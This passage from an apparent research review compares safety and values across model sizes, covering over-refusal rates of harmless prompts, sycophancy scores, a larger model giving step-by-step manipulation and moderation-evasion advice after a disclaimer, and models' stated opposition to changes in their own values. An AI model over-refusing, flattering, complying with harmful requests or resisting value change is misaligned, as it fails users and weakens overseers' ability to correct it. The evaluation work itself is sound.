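Newly written prompts can reveal differences that older benchmarks miss. For *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) had a language model write harmful prompts based on records of real AI incidents, along with variations on them, for a final set of 1,768 prompts. A moderation model, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The researchers also tested whether models refused 684 harmless prompts.

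| Model | Unsafe answers to harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 6.2% | 3.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14.5% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.4% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.3% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.9% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3.5 35B (mixture of experts) | 1.4% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5 122B (mixture of experts) | 1.1% | 16.4% |
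| gpt-oss 20B | 2.9% | 21.8% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 0.6% | 12.7% |

Gemma 3 27B gave unsafe answers more than twice as often as Gemma 3 1B, a gap of 8.3 points. Sampling noise can't explain this gap, since its standard error is about 1 point, but the small difference between the 12B and 27B models could easily be noise. On a set of established safety tests, the 1B and 27B models' safety scores differed by only 1.1 points, so an evaluator using those tests would have missed most of the gap.

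Random variation in training is harder to rule out because Google released only one model of each size. If the four models differed only by chance, the two smallest would still be the two safest one time in six.

The size of the gap is also uncertain. Deniz and colleagues favoured prompts on which models disagreed, and they chose them using a set of models that included several sizes each of Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen2.5. The benchmark therefore probably shows larger differences than ordinary requests would.

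Some of the published figures are also hard to reconcile. The unsafe rates for cyber threats are multiples of 1/118 for the Gemma 3 models and 1/151 for the others, which suggests that Gemma 3 answered a different set of prompts. In a separate comparison of judges, the main judge rated 13.5% of Gemma 3 27B's answers safe, compared with 85.5% in the main results. The results for the Gemma 3 models are probably comparable with each other, but not with those for other families.

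The other families show no common trend. Qwen3.5's rate of unsafe answers varied by only half a point between sizes, but it was so close to zero that it had little room to vary. Its 27B and 122B models refused about 5 points fewer harmless prompts than the rest of the family, which is probably more than noise. The larger gpt-oss model did better than the smaller one on both measures. In the Llama 3 family, the 8B model's unsafe rate was about 15% lower than the 70B model's, but the rate did not keep falling in the 3B and 1B models.

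### Sycophancy in Gemini models

The difference between larger and smaller models can also reverse from one generation of a product line to the next. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) tested eight Gemini models for sycophancy on 350 prompts, such as demands for praise and questions with false premises. Each model answered with no added instructions, with a short instruction to correct false premises, and with a longer reasoning procedure. A judge scored the 8,830 responses from 1 (neutral or an appropriate refusal) to 5 (enthusiastic agreement).

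| Generation | Pro | Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.94 | 1.71 |
| Gemini 3.0 | 1.46 | 1.53 |

Google does not publish the parameter counts of these models, but it markets Pro as the more capable version and Flash as the faster, cheaper one. Pro was more sycophantic than Flash in generation 2.5 and slightly less sycophantic in generation 3.0. The generation 3.0 gap is small compared with the standard deviation of individual responses, which is about 1 point.

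How the models compare also depends on the type of prompt. When users demanded praise and the models had no added instructions, the two versions of Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 3.19 and 3.29, while Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 2.64. Comparing the models on flattery alone therefore leads to the opposite conclusion from comparing their overall averages.

The judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was one of the tested models. Keough compared its scores with those of DeepSeek V3, which were 0.34 points lower on average, and found no sign that the judge favoured its own generation. A panel of five people, including Keough and three family members, rated 73 responses. The judge's sycophancy scores correlated with the panel's at only 0.23. That correlation is too weak to support conclusions from a difference of less than a tenth of a point, though the 0.23-point gap in generation 2.5 is stronger evidence.

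### Why size might affect refusals

A small model may react to alarming words without working out what the user wants. In one of Al Hasan and Biswas's examples, Llama 2 was asked about stopping a computer program and refused to help kill "any living being, including a Python process". This explanation fits the higher over-refusal rates of the smallest models in their study. It also fits Gemma 3 1B, which refused about ten times as many harmless prompts as the larger Gemma 3 models. A model that refuses anything that sounds alarming will also refuse more harmful requests, so it can look safer without being better at recognizing harm.

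Larger models can also comply more fully with harmful requests. Deniz and colleagues describe a pattern in which Gemma 3 27B gives an ethical warning and then answers in full. When asked how to exploit a teammate's fear of letting others down, it wrote a strong disclaimer followed by step-by-step advice on manipulation, while Gemma 3 1B refused. When asked how someone might word posts about an eating disorder so that moderators would not remove them, the 27B model explained how to evade filters, while the 1B model gave only general advice on phrasing.

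In the second example, the smaller model did not refuse, but its answer was safe because it was less useful to someone trying to evade moderation. SSP-Bench counts both refusals and harmless answers as safe, so its overall rates do not show how much of the gap comes from each. The researchers also based their explanation on examples they read by hand from a separate set of prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas's three labels would separate the two causes. If small models were safer only because they were less capable, they would give more harmless answers to harmful prompts rather than more refusals.

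Greater ability can also make a model safer if it helps the model recognize disguised harmful requests. The gpt-oss results are consistent with this, since the larger model refused fewer harmless prompts and gave fewer unsafe answers to harmful ones.

The differences might instead come from how developers train each size. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compares the refusals of Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B on 200 harmful prompts. Qwen's developers trained the 8B model by distillation and the 32B model with the full post-training process, so any difference in refusals could come from size, training method or both.

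Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, can make a family look either more or less consistent. The small model may inherit the larger one's refusal behaviour if its training examples include refusals of harmful requests. If the examples contain few harmful requests, it may learn the larger model's abilities but not its refusals. Models distilled from the same larger model can also behave differently. The 7B and 32B versions of DeepSeek R1 both learned from the full R1, yet one complied with harmful requests almost twice as often as the other.

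Pretraining can also differ between model sizes. Google trained Gemma 3 27B on seven times as much text as Gemma 3 1B, so the SSP-Bench comparison varies the amount of training along with the size. The three Ministral models, by contrast, all come from one pretraining run, so they may be more alike than separately trained models of the same sizes.

### Refusals from filters

When an evaluator tests a model through a company's interface, a refusal may come from a separate filter that checks the request or the answer. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on 141 prompts about protein design, with five attempts per prompt. The prompts form 47 groups of three. Within each group, the kind of task stays the same but the target is benign, borderline or dual-use, for example a human protein, a tuberculosis protein or a bacterial toxin. A separate set of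 15 prompts contained open requests for harmful results. The table shows the refusal rates for three pairs of larger and smaller models.

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 15.7% | 42.1% | 10.7% |
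| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.0% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 45.3% |

In both the OpenAI and Google pairs, the larger model refused far more often than the smaller one. GPT-5.5 refused every openly harmful request, while GPT-5.4 Mini refused about one in nine. These two models come from different releases, so size may not be the only cause.

The two Claude models look almost identical, but this may be weak evidence about their weights. All the Claude refusals of openly harmful prompts were marked as coming from a content filter. On the main set, the judges classified 99.8% of the refusals by the four Claude models in the study as appeals to safety policy.

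Weidener and colleagues also tested four other versions of the general instructions that precede each conversation, using 36 prompts and five models. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still refused every borderline and dual-use prompt, and their overall refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points. The rates for the three models from other companies varied by 27 to 87 points. The researchers therefore attribute the high refusal rates to Anthropic's whole service rather than to the models' weights alone. The stable rates do not prove that a filter was responsible, because a model could also learn to refuse regardless of these instructions. The filter markings are more direct evidence.

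A filter that covers several models can make them look alike even if they would respond differently without it. Developers can also change the filter without retraining the models. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of the benign prompts, more than twice as many as Opus 4.6, and outside testers cannot tell whether Anthropic changed the weights, the filter or both.

Other researchers have run into the same problem. Wintermute and colleagues (2026) tested 16 combinations of models and agent software on 107 biology tasks. Most refusals came from filters in the providers' interfaces, which acted before the model began to reason about the task. Bugaud (2026), in *Unpredictable Safety*, tested commercial models through GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Claude Opus 4.7, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 gave harmful help in 0.2%, 0.7% and 1.2% of cases, respectively. Bugaud points out that these rates, which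 look consistent across the three models, measure the product, including the vendor's instructions and filters, rather than the raw model.

Whether a refusal comes from the model or from a separate filter matters when the developer offers the model through another company or when the weights become public, because the filter may not be included. It may not matter to a customer who always uses the same service.

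### What a clean test needs

To isolate the effect of size, researchers would need to train several models of each size, with the same data recipe and post-training, and test them without filters. They would also have to decide how much text to train each size on. Using the same amount for every size would show what happens when only the number of parameters changes. Using proportionally more text for larger models would be closer to how developers build families, but would combine the effects of size and training length.

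Repeated runs are necessary because models of different sizes normally come from separate pretraining runs, so their refusal profiles would differ even if size had no effect. Among 1-billion-parameter models, Chang and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.81 between profiles from different runs on the same data. If profiles from different sizes also correlated at 0.81, size would add nothing to the difference, but a lower correlation, such as 0.70, would suggest that size, or something that changes with it, has its own effect.

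The same applies to average rates. In that study, a model's average compliance rate was typically 3.44 points from the average for its recipe. The difference between single models of two sizes would then have a standard error of √2 × 3.44 = 4.9 points, so only a gap above about 9.5 points would be significant. With three runs per size, the threshold would fall to about 5.5 points. Averages probably vary less between runs when models rarely comply, so the 8.3-point gap between the Gemma 3 models may well be real, but outside researchers can't check without more runs of each size.

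Fine-tuning by customers adds variation. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports results for 40 combinations of model and harmless dataset, with three seeds each. Compliance with harmful requests differed between seeds by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. In four combinations, one seed weakened the model's refusals enough to cross the study's threshold while another did not. Someone comparing two fine-tuned model sizes with one seed each could therefore mistake a seed effect for a size effect.

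Some existing studies meet part of this standard. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) applied the same safety training to Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. At every size, training on answers that contained an explicit refusal increased refusals of harmless prompts. Training on only the reasons for refusing led to the fewest such refusals, with similar safety on harmful prompts. A change in post-training can therefore have the same kind of effect on small and large models. But the developers released only one pretraining run of each size, so differences between sizes could come from size itself or from chance in pretraining.

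Research on how models represent refusal internally offers more indirect evidence. Chang and colleagues cite a study by Oozeer and colleagues (2025) that used a learned mapping to transfer refusal from one model size to another. This suggests that the two sizes represent refusal in related ways, but they could still differ in which requests they treat as harmful.

Chang and colleagues' own comparison of three small model sizes comes closest to a clean test, because it has several pretraining runs at each size and uses the same post-training throughout. Average compliance with harmful requests fell from 78% at 150 million parameters to 49% at 1 billion, a much larger difference than is typical between runs of the same size. Gemma 3 showed the opposite trend, although its smallest model in SSP-Bench was as large as the largest one in this comparison.

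## Moral and political judgments across model sizes

Refusals show no common trend across model sizes, but several researchers report one for moral and political judgments. They compare released models, nearly always with one pretraining run of each, so training data and post-training again vary along with size. Some measure how consistent a model's preferences are, and others measure how closely its judgments match those of a group of people. They least often measure how much a small model and a large one agree, which a developer needs to know to tell whether the two share values.

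### Driving dilemmas and the human average

The Moral Machine is an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare when it cannot avoid a fatal collision. People in 233 countries and territories made about 40 million choices in it. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) gave dilemmas of this kind to 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Each standard model answered 10,000 dilemmas, and models that reason at length before answering were given 5,000 each.

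The dilemmas varied nine factors. Four were the age, gender, social status and physical fitness of those at risk. The others were whether they were humans or pets, how many there were, whether they were crossing legally, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve. For each factor, Takemoto estimated how much it changes the probability of being spared when everything else stays the same. A model that spares young people 65% of the time and elderly people 45% of the time, for example, has an age effect of 0.20. Nine such effects make up a model's profile, and the human answers give nine more for the average participant. The distance between the two profiles is:

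D = √((m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²)

Here m stands for the model's effects and h for the human ones. Larger models were closer to the human average, and the relationship roughly followed a power law:

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

where S is the number of parameters. Ten times as many parameters multiply the distance by 10^(−0.10) = 0.79, a cut of about 21%. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters multiplies it by 8.75^(−0.10) = 0.80, a cut of about 20%. Halving the distance would take about 1,000 times as many parameters, since 2^10 = 1,024.

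Size explained half of the variance in distance from the human average on a logarithmic scale (R² = 0.50). In a second analysis, Takemoto gave each family its own starting level and slope. The remaining scatter had a standard deviation of 0.095 on the log₁₀ scale, so a typical model is about 25% further from the human average or 20% closer to it than its size and family predict. This scatter is as large as the expected reduction in distance from 8 to 70 billion parameters. If the deviations are independent and follow a bell curve, the 8B model would be closer to the human average than the 70B model of its family about one time in four. Comparisons between sizes may be more predictable within a single generation, because Takemoto's families combine several.

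Model size appears to matter less when models reason at length. Takemoto's fullest analysis gives an exponent of −0.12 for standard models, which means that ten times the parameters cut the distance from the human average by about 24%. For reasoning models, its estimates imply an exponent of only about −0.06, or a cut of about 14%. The reasoning models were already closer to the human average, especially the small ones. A small model with reasoning switched on may therefore judge these dilemmas more like a large model than like itself with reasoning switched off.

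Release date made no detectable difference, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which leaves little time for a trend to appear. The sizes of the GPT and Claude models are third-party estimates. Some of the 75 results come from the same model run with reasoning on and off, so they are not all independent.

It is also unclear whether the slope is the same in every family. Each family group had only 8 to 19 configurations. The analysis estimated a correlation of exactly −1 between a family's starting level and its slope, which usually means there is too little data to estimate both.

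Takemoto also reports that large models cluster more tightly around the trend than small ones, and suggests that moral judgment becomes more reliable with scale. This observation is based on the plot, without a statistical test. The models come from different families, so their spread reflects both developers' choices and chance, and can't show how much two pretraining runs of the same size would differ. Small models may scatter more because more kinds of developer can afford to train them, or because weak models answer less consistently.

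Two models can both move closer to people's judgments and still disagree with each other. Suppose that people favour the young by 0.3 on average, one model by 0.5 and another by 0.1. Both models are 0.2 from the human average but 0.4 from each other. In general, two models at distance D from people can be anywhere from 0 to 2D apart. This maximum shrinks with D, but only by about a fifth between 8 and 70 billion parameters.

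The distance, D, also depends on how strong a model's preferences are. If a model chose at random, all nine of its effects would be zero, and D would equal the overall strength of the human preferences. D could therefore fall with size partly because larger models answer less randomly, even if they favour the same considerations as smaller ones.

### Coherence within a model and agreement between models

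Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured directly how definite and consistent models' preferences are. They had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders, which gave a probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other. They then fitted a utility (a measure of how much the model values an outcome) to every item, treating it as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

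P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

The function Φ turns a lead in standard deviations into a probability. With no lead, the model picks x half the time, and with a lead of one standard deviation it picks x 84% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues used accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, as a stand-in for scale. Models with higher scores were more decisive, with choice probabilities further from 50%. Their preferences were also more *transitive*, so a model that preferred A to B and B to C was more likely to prefer A to C. Coin flips would produce a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. For the largest models, the rate was below 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted the choices of higher-scoring models more accurately. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum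 fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, repeated the test but made each model start on the task it picked, so that its choices had consequences. They gave 20 models from ten providers pairs of questions, mostly from Quora, and pairs of work tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark based on real occupations. They compared the results with a capability index rather than parameter counts. As capability rose, preferences became stronger on both the Quora-style questions (r = 0.51) and the work tasks (r = 0.55), and cycles became rarer on the Quora-style questions (r = −0.67).

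The evidence for coherence is weaker after accounting for position bias, a tendency to pick whichever option comes first or second. Without the most biased models, the correlation between capability and cycles was −0.60 for questions (14 models) and −0.25 for work tasks (13 models), the latter not distinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models, because a preference that depends on the order of the options is incoherent whatever its cause. That is reasonable for predicting behaviour, but part of the trend in those results reflects position bias in some of the weaker models.

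The two Llama models in this experiment go against the trend. Between two work tasks that it valued equally, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first by odds of 257 to 1, compared with about 11 to 1 for Llama 3.1 8B. On questions, the larger model favoured the first option by 16 to 1, while the smaller one favoured the second by 1.5 to 1. The two models come from different releases, so size may not be the cause. Still, a trend across 20 models from ten providers need not hold between two sizes of one family.

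Two models can both be coherent and still rank outcomes in exactly opposite orders. If one ranks three outcomes A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, neither ranking contains a cycle, and both models may be fully decisive. A finding that larger models are more coherent therefore does not imply that they share values with each other or with smaller models in the same family.

Mazeika and colleagues separately examined agreement between models, which they call "utility convergence". For every pair of models, they calculated the cosine similarity between the two lists of utilities (1 if the lists are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated). Similarity rose with MMLU scores, including between models from different developers. They suggest that the models converge because their pretraining data overlaps.

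Less noise could produce the same pattern, because raw similarity would rise as models became more coherent even if their underlying preferences had always been equally alike. Applying the noise correction that Chang and colleagues used for refusal profiles could distinguish between the two explanations.

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, agreement between models depended on the level of detail. The table gives the median rank correlation across all pairs of the 20 models.

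| What the models ranked | Median correlation between two models |
|---|---|
| Ten categories of question | 0.79 |
| Individual questions | 0.63 |
| Nine sectors of the economy | 0.53 |
| Individual work tasks | 0.46 |

Some disagreements over individual items don't show up in the category scores, as with average refusal rates. On sectors, the correlations between several pairs of models were near zero or slightly negative.

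On the work tasks, weaker models tended to agree more with each other, as did stronger models. If this holds within product families, a company's largest model could have more in common with a competitor's largest model than with its own small one. The medians combine pairs from all providers, so they can't show whether that is the case. The experiment also measured which tasks models prefer, which is quite different from moral judgment, although all 20 models avoided questions that asked for an ethical judgment.

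Some preferences also change in content as models become more capable. Mazeika and colleagues found that models with higher MMLU scores were less favourable to an AI gaining power by force and more opposed to future changes in their own values. Their attitude to an AI gaining power without force showed no trend. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, more capable models were more likely to choose the shorter version of a task when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. A test of a small model could therefore predict some of a larger model's preferences well and others badly. Both experiments used a limited range of prompts, and preferences can change with context, as Trhlik and colleagues found when they varied the writing task.

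### Political positions by size

Political questions seem to give a simpler result, with larger models further to the left. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, tested seven open-weight models with the Wahl-O-Mat, a German website that helps voters compare their views with those of the parties. Each model answered "yes", "neutral" or "no" to 38 statements from the 2025 federal election, such as whether motorways should have a general speed limit. A model's agreement with a party is:

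agreement = average over the statements of (1 − ½ × |A − B|)

A is the party's answer and B is the model's, each coded 0 for yes, 1 for neutral and 2 for no. Identical answers score 1, opposite answers score 0, and a neutral answer paired with a yes or no scores ½.

The researchers then used each model's agreement with five parties to assign seats in an imaginary parliament, and calculated the parliament's average position from left to right. A score of 100% left would mean that Die Linke held every seat. The three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters leaned left by 9% on average, the two with 32 billion by 14%, and the two with 70 billion by 22%. Every model leaned further left than all the models in smaller size groups. If size made no difference, this would happen by chance one time in 210.

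Most of these comparisons, though, are between models from different developers. Only Llama 2 and Llama 3 appear in two sizes. The table shows their agreement with the left-wing Die Linke and the far-right AfD.

| Model | Die Linke (English) | AfD (English) | Gap in English | Gap in German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 62.8% | 40.8% | 22.0 points | 14.5 points |
| Llama 2 70B | 75.0% | 29.0% | 46.1 | 38.2 |
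| Llama 3 8B | 63.2% | 38.2% | 25.0 | 30.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.0% | 25.0% | 54.0 | 51.3 |

In both generations, the larger model agreed more with the left and less with the far right. With only two pairs of models, both would show this pattern by chance one time in four. The test also has only 38 statements. In English, the two sizes of Llama 3 differ by a net six statements in their agreement with Die Linke and by a net five in their agreement with the AfD.

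Neutral answers complicate the comparison, because a model that always answers "neutral" agrees 50% with any party that takes a side on every statement, and so appears to be in the centre. Mistral 7B answered "neutral" to all but three of the English statements, which lowers the average for the small models. Neutral answers cannot explain the gap between the Llama 3 models in English, because neither model gave any. But a small model that said yes and no haphazardly would also agree about 50% with every party. To find out whether it holds more moderate views or only less consistent ones, a researcher would have to ask it the same questions several times in different words.

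Translating the statements also moved a model's position, by 3.5 points on average. Llama 2 7B moved 6.8 points further left in English, about half the average difference between the smallest and largest models. Exler and colleagues found that the Llama 3 models leaned about 3 points further left than Llama 2 models of similar size, so a family's position does not depend on size alone.

Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, found a similar pattern without asking models for opinions. They inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from news reports and had seven models judge whether each sentence was positive, negative or neutral about the person. An unbiased model would give a sentence the same label whatever the name. The test covered six languages and produced nearly 25 million judgments.

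Llama 3 70B was more negative than Llama 3 8B about right-wing and far-right politicians, and more positive about those on the left and centre-left. Qwen 72B differed from Qwen 7B in the same way. In Arabic, Llama 3 70B showed a significant bias against far-right politicians, but the 8B model did not. Qwen 72B was also more consistent across languages than Qwen 7B.

One possible reason is that larger models contain more information about the politicians, and a model can't apply political associations to a name it has no information about. When Elbouanani and colleagues replaced the politicians with invented people of the same gender, age and country, most of the bias disappeared. If so, the two sizes may have learned the same attitudes from their training text, but the smaller one can apply them to fewer people. The researchers assume that models in one family were trained on similar text,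 though the developers have not published the data.

The very large number of judgments makes the measurement precise, but the experiment has only one model of each size in two families, and its Llama 3 pair overlaps with the one Exler and colleagues tested. Together, the two studies have three separate pairs (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen), and the larger model has the stronger leaning in each. If chance alone decided which model leaned more strongly, it would be the larger one in all three pairs one time in eight.

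### Closer to people on one test, further away on another

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Takemoto. Kirgis had 21 models rate 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong), and compared their ratings with those from an earlier survey of US adults. Most descriptions show a breach of one of the six moral concerns in Jotautaitė and colleagues' dilemmas, such as authority or loyalty. In one, a girl ignores her father's orders and takes the car after her curfew. In another, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year.

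On average, the models judged breaches of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the Americans did, and breaches of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. The largest difference was over loyalty. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train models to value. Kirgis also compared whole profiles using principal component analysis, which reduces many ratings to the few dimensions along which models differ most. On these dimensions, the newer and more capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were further from the American average than earlier and smaller ones. Kirgis reports this shift for "almost all" providers.

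Kirgis's evidence on size is weaker than Takemoto's. Kirgis describes models' positions on a map but does not estimate how those positions change with size. Most companies do not publish their models' sizes, and the more capable models are usually also newer. Still, the two studies' conclusions could both be correct, because their tests cover different parts of morality.

Several of the Moral Machine's factors concern how many lives are at stake and whose they are. A model that learns to give more weight to preventing harm may come closer to the human average on those questions. The same change could lead it to judge disobedience and disloyalty more leniently, since they often hurt nobody. Suppose people's preference for saving the larger group has an effect of 0.5, and they rate the girl who takes the car at 2.0. On the same two measures, a small model might score 0.2 and 1.9, and a large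 one 0.45 and 1.2. Giving more weight to preventing harm would then have brought the larger model closer to people on the dilemma but moved it further from them on the girl's disobedience.

Indecision also affects the results differently depending on the answer format. On a scale from 0 to 4, a weak model that rates everything around 2 can never be more than about 2 points from the human average, while a model that gives ratings near the ends of the scale can be almost 4 points away. In the driving dilemmas, an indecisive model shows effects near zero, which is far from the human average wherever people have strong preferences. Becoming more decisive could therefore, by itself, bring a larger model closer to people in Takemoto's test and move it further away in Kirgis's.

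The human reference group can have a similar effect. If Americans rate an act at 2.0 and another population rates it at 1.2, a model whose rating changes from 1.9 to 1.3 moves away from the Americans and towards the other population. Takemoto compared models with the Moral Machine's volunteers, who came from all over the world, and Kirgis compared them with a sample meant to represent US adults. The difference in reference groups probably explains less of the contradiction than the difference in questions does, because most of the Moral Machine's volunteers also came from Western countries.

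The studies also tested different models. Takemoto included many with fewer than 10 billion parameters, some of which may have struggled with the dilemmas, while most of Kirgis's were leading commercial systems. Models might first move closer to human judgments as they learn to answer sensibly, then move away as post-training gives them a distinct character. Takemoto's power law has no such turning point, but it describes only one test. A direct comparison would require giving both tests to the same models and people.

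Given the contradiction, developers cannot predict one size's judgments from another's using a general rule that larger models are closer to human values. A judgment is also not worse just because it is further from the average person's. For example, developers may deliberately train a model to be more concerned about cruelty than the average survey respondent.

### Size, training stage and family in 106 models

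A broader study, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), found a third answer. It gave 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and asked each question in 625 invented situations, or about 150,000 queries per model. It converted the answers into scores on ten basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including power, tradition, benevolence and self-direction, and compared them with the answers of about 95,000 people.

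To separate the influences on a model's values, they specified a regression for each of the ten scores:

score = β₀ + β₁ × log(parameters) + β₂ × stage + β₃ × family + error

The stage is 0 for a base model and 1 for an instruction-tuned model. β₁ is the shift that comes with greater size when stage and family stay the same, β₂ is the shift from instruction tuning, and β₃ captures differences between families. The equation improves on comparing large and small models directly, but it assumes that size shifts a value by the same amount in every family. The error term includes chance variation in pretraining and everything else the equation leaves out.

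Zhang and colleagues conclude that the data and objectives of post-training, not just a model's size, determine which way its values move. The table illustrates this with their results for Qwen2.5. It gives the distance from the human average on a two-dimensional map of the ten values, before and after instruction tuning.

| Size of Qwen2.5 | Base model | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 2.22 | 0.70 |
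| 1.5 billion | 3.03 | 2.51 |
| 3 billion | 1.81 | 5.13 |
| 7 billion | 4.07 | 4.45 |
| 14 billion | 6.38 | 2.90 |

Among the base models, the largest was the furthest from the human average. After instruction tuning, the 3B model was the furthest, and the 14B model had moved much closer. Instruction tuning therefore moved some sizes towards the human average and others away from it. Other generations of Qwen show different patterns. Of the three sizes of the older Qwen1.5 base model on the map, the 14B was the closest to the human average, at a distance of 3.11, compared with 6.59 for the 1.8B and 7.11 for the 7B.

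These distances are rough, because reducing ten values to two dimensions distorts them. With all ten values, the distances for Qwen2.5 were 0.70 at 3 billion parameters, 0.91 at 7 billion and 0.77 at 14 billion. They don't rise or fall steadily with size, and their order matches neither column of the table.

The 12 commercial models listed in the paper were 0.95 from the human average, and the ten small open models were 0.75 from it. This resembles Kirgis's finding, but the two groups come mostly from different developers. Within OpenAI's range, by contrast, GPT-4o mini was further from the human average than GPT-4o (1.14 against 0.95), and GPT-4.1 mini was slightly further than GPT-4.1 (1.07 against 1.03).

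Zhang and colleagues also argue that larger models have more concentrated values, but their figures give only mixed support. The commercial models' answers varied more across situations than the small open models' answers did, with an average dispersion of 0.159 compared with 0.110. The commercial models' distances from the human average were also no more uniform, ranging from 0.54 for Doubao 1.5 to 1.51 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 0.41 to 1.15 for the small models. This is a reason for caution about the narrowing spread that Takemoto saw among large models, although the two studies measure different things.

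The researchers' list of each model's three strongest values comes closest to a direct comparison of family members.

| Model | Three strongest values, in order |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Stimulation, hedonism, self-direction |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Stimulation, self-direction, hedonism |
| GPT-4o | Stimulation, universalism, achievement |
| GPT-4o mini | Stimulation, hedonism, self-direction |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Achievement, stimulation, conformity |
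| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Stimulation, achievement, conformity |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Achievement, benevolence, hedonism |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Self-direction, achievement, stimulation |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Self-direction, universalism, hedonism |

The two GPT-4.1 models share all three top values, as do the two Claude models. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini share only one, and GPT-4o mini has the same list as GPT-4.1, a larger model from another generation. Any two sizes of Qwen2.5 also share just one value. Two lists of three picked at random from ten values would share 0.9 on average, so the Qwen2.5 lists overlap hardly more than random lists would. The measure is coarse, since a small change in a score can move a value in or out of the top three. Still, some pairs match closely and others barely at all, so it would be risky to assume that a small model has the same priorities as a larger one in its family.

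## What tests of one model show about the rest of its family

A family certificate extends results from tested models to untested ones. The evidence needed depends on the claim. An evaluator who finds a harmful compliance rate below some limit could claim that the tested model meets the limit, that the average model from the same training procedure does, or that nearly every model from that procedure does.

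### Three claims from one test

A claim about one set of weights needs only a sound test of those weights. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes how the certification company TÜV AUSTRIA tests AI systems. Its auditors require a statistical definition of the system's area of use and risk-based minimum performance levels. They then test the system on independent samples from that area. The samples are inputs to one system, so the result doesn't show how a retrained version would perform.

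Supporting the claim about the average requires several training runs. Sellam and colleagues define this average as the expected score over all possible seeds and estimate it with the mean over the seeds they have. Their Multi-Bootstrap can test whether the average is above a chosen threshold. But many individual models can exceed a limit even when the average meets it, so supporting the claim about nearly every model also requires evidence of how much scores vary between runs.

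The 150 models that Chang and colleagues built from repeated pretraining and post-training provide realistic numbers for an example. Suppose the limit is a compliance rate of 55%, and one model complies with 50% of the test requests. (Both figures are high because these models had weak safety training and the judge counted many refusals as compliance.)

- **These weights.** With 20 responses to each of about 3,200 requests, sampling adds an error of only 0.15 points. The model clearly meets the limit on these requests.
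- **The average model.** A single model estimates its recipe's average with a standard error of 3.44 points. The 95% upper limit for the average is 50 + 1.645 × 3.44 = 55.7%, slightly too high. If three models from separate pretraining runs averaged 50%, the standard error would fall to 1.99 points and the upper limit to 53.3%, which is low enough.
- **Nearly every model.** Even if the evaluator knew that the average was exactly 50%, single models would still vary around it with a standard deviation of 3.44 points. If they follow a bell curve, about 7% of them exceed 55%. A claim that 95% of models meet the limit would be false, and further testing could not change that.

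An average over several models can also mislead when someone uses it to describe a single model. *ConvMemory v2* (2026), which concerns a small model for searching past conversations, reports a headline score averaged over five training seeds. The researchers had not saved the weights from those five runs, so they released a model from a separate run and warn that its score may differ from the average.

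### What additional runs add

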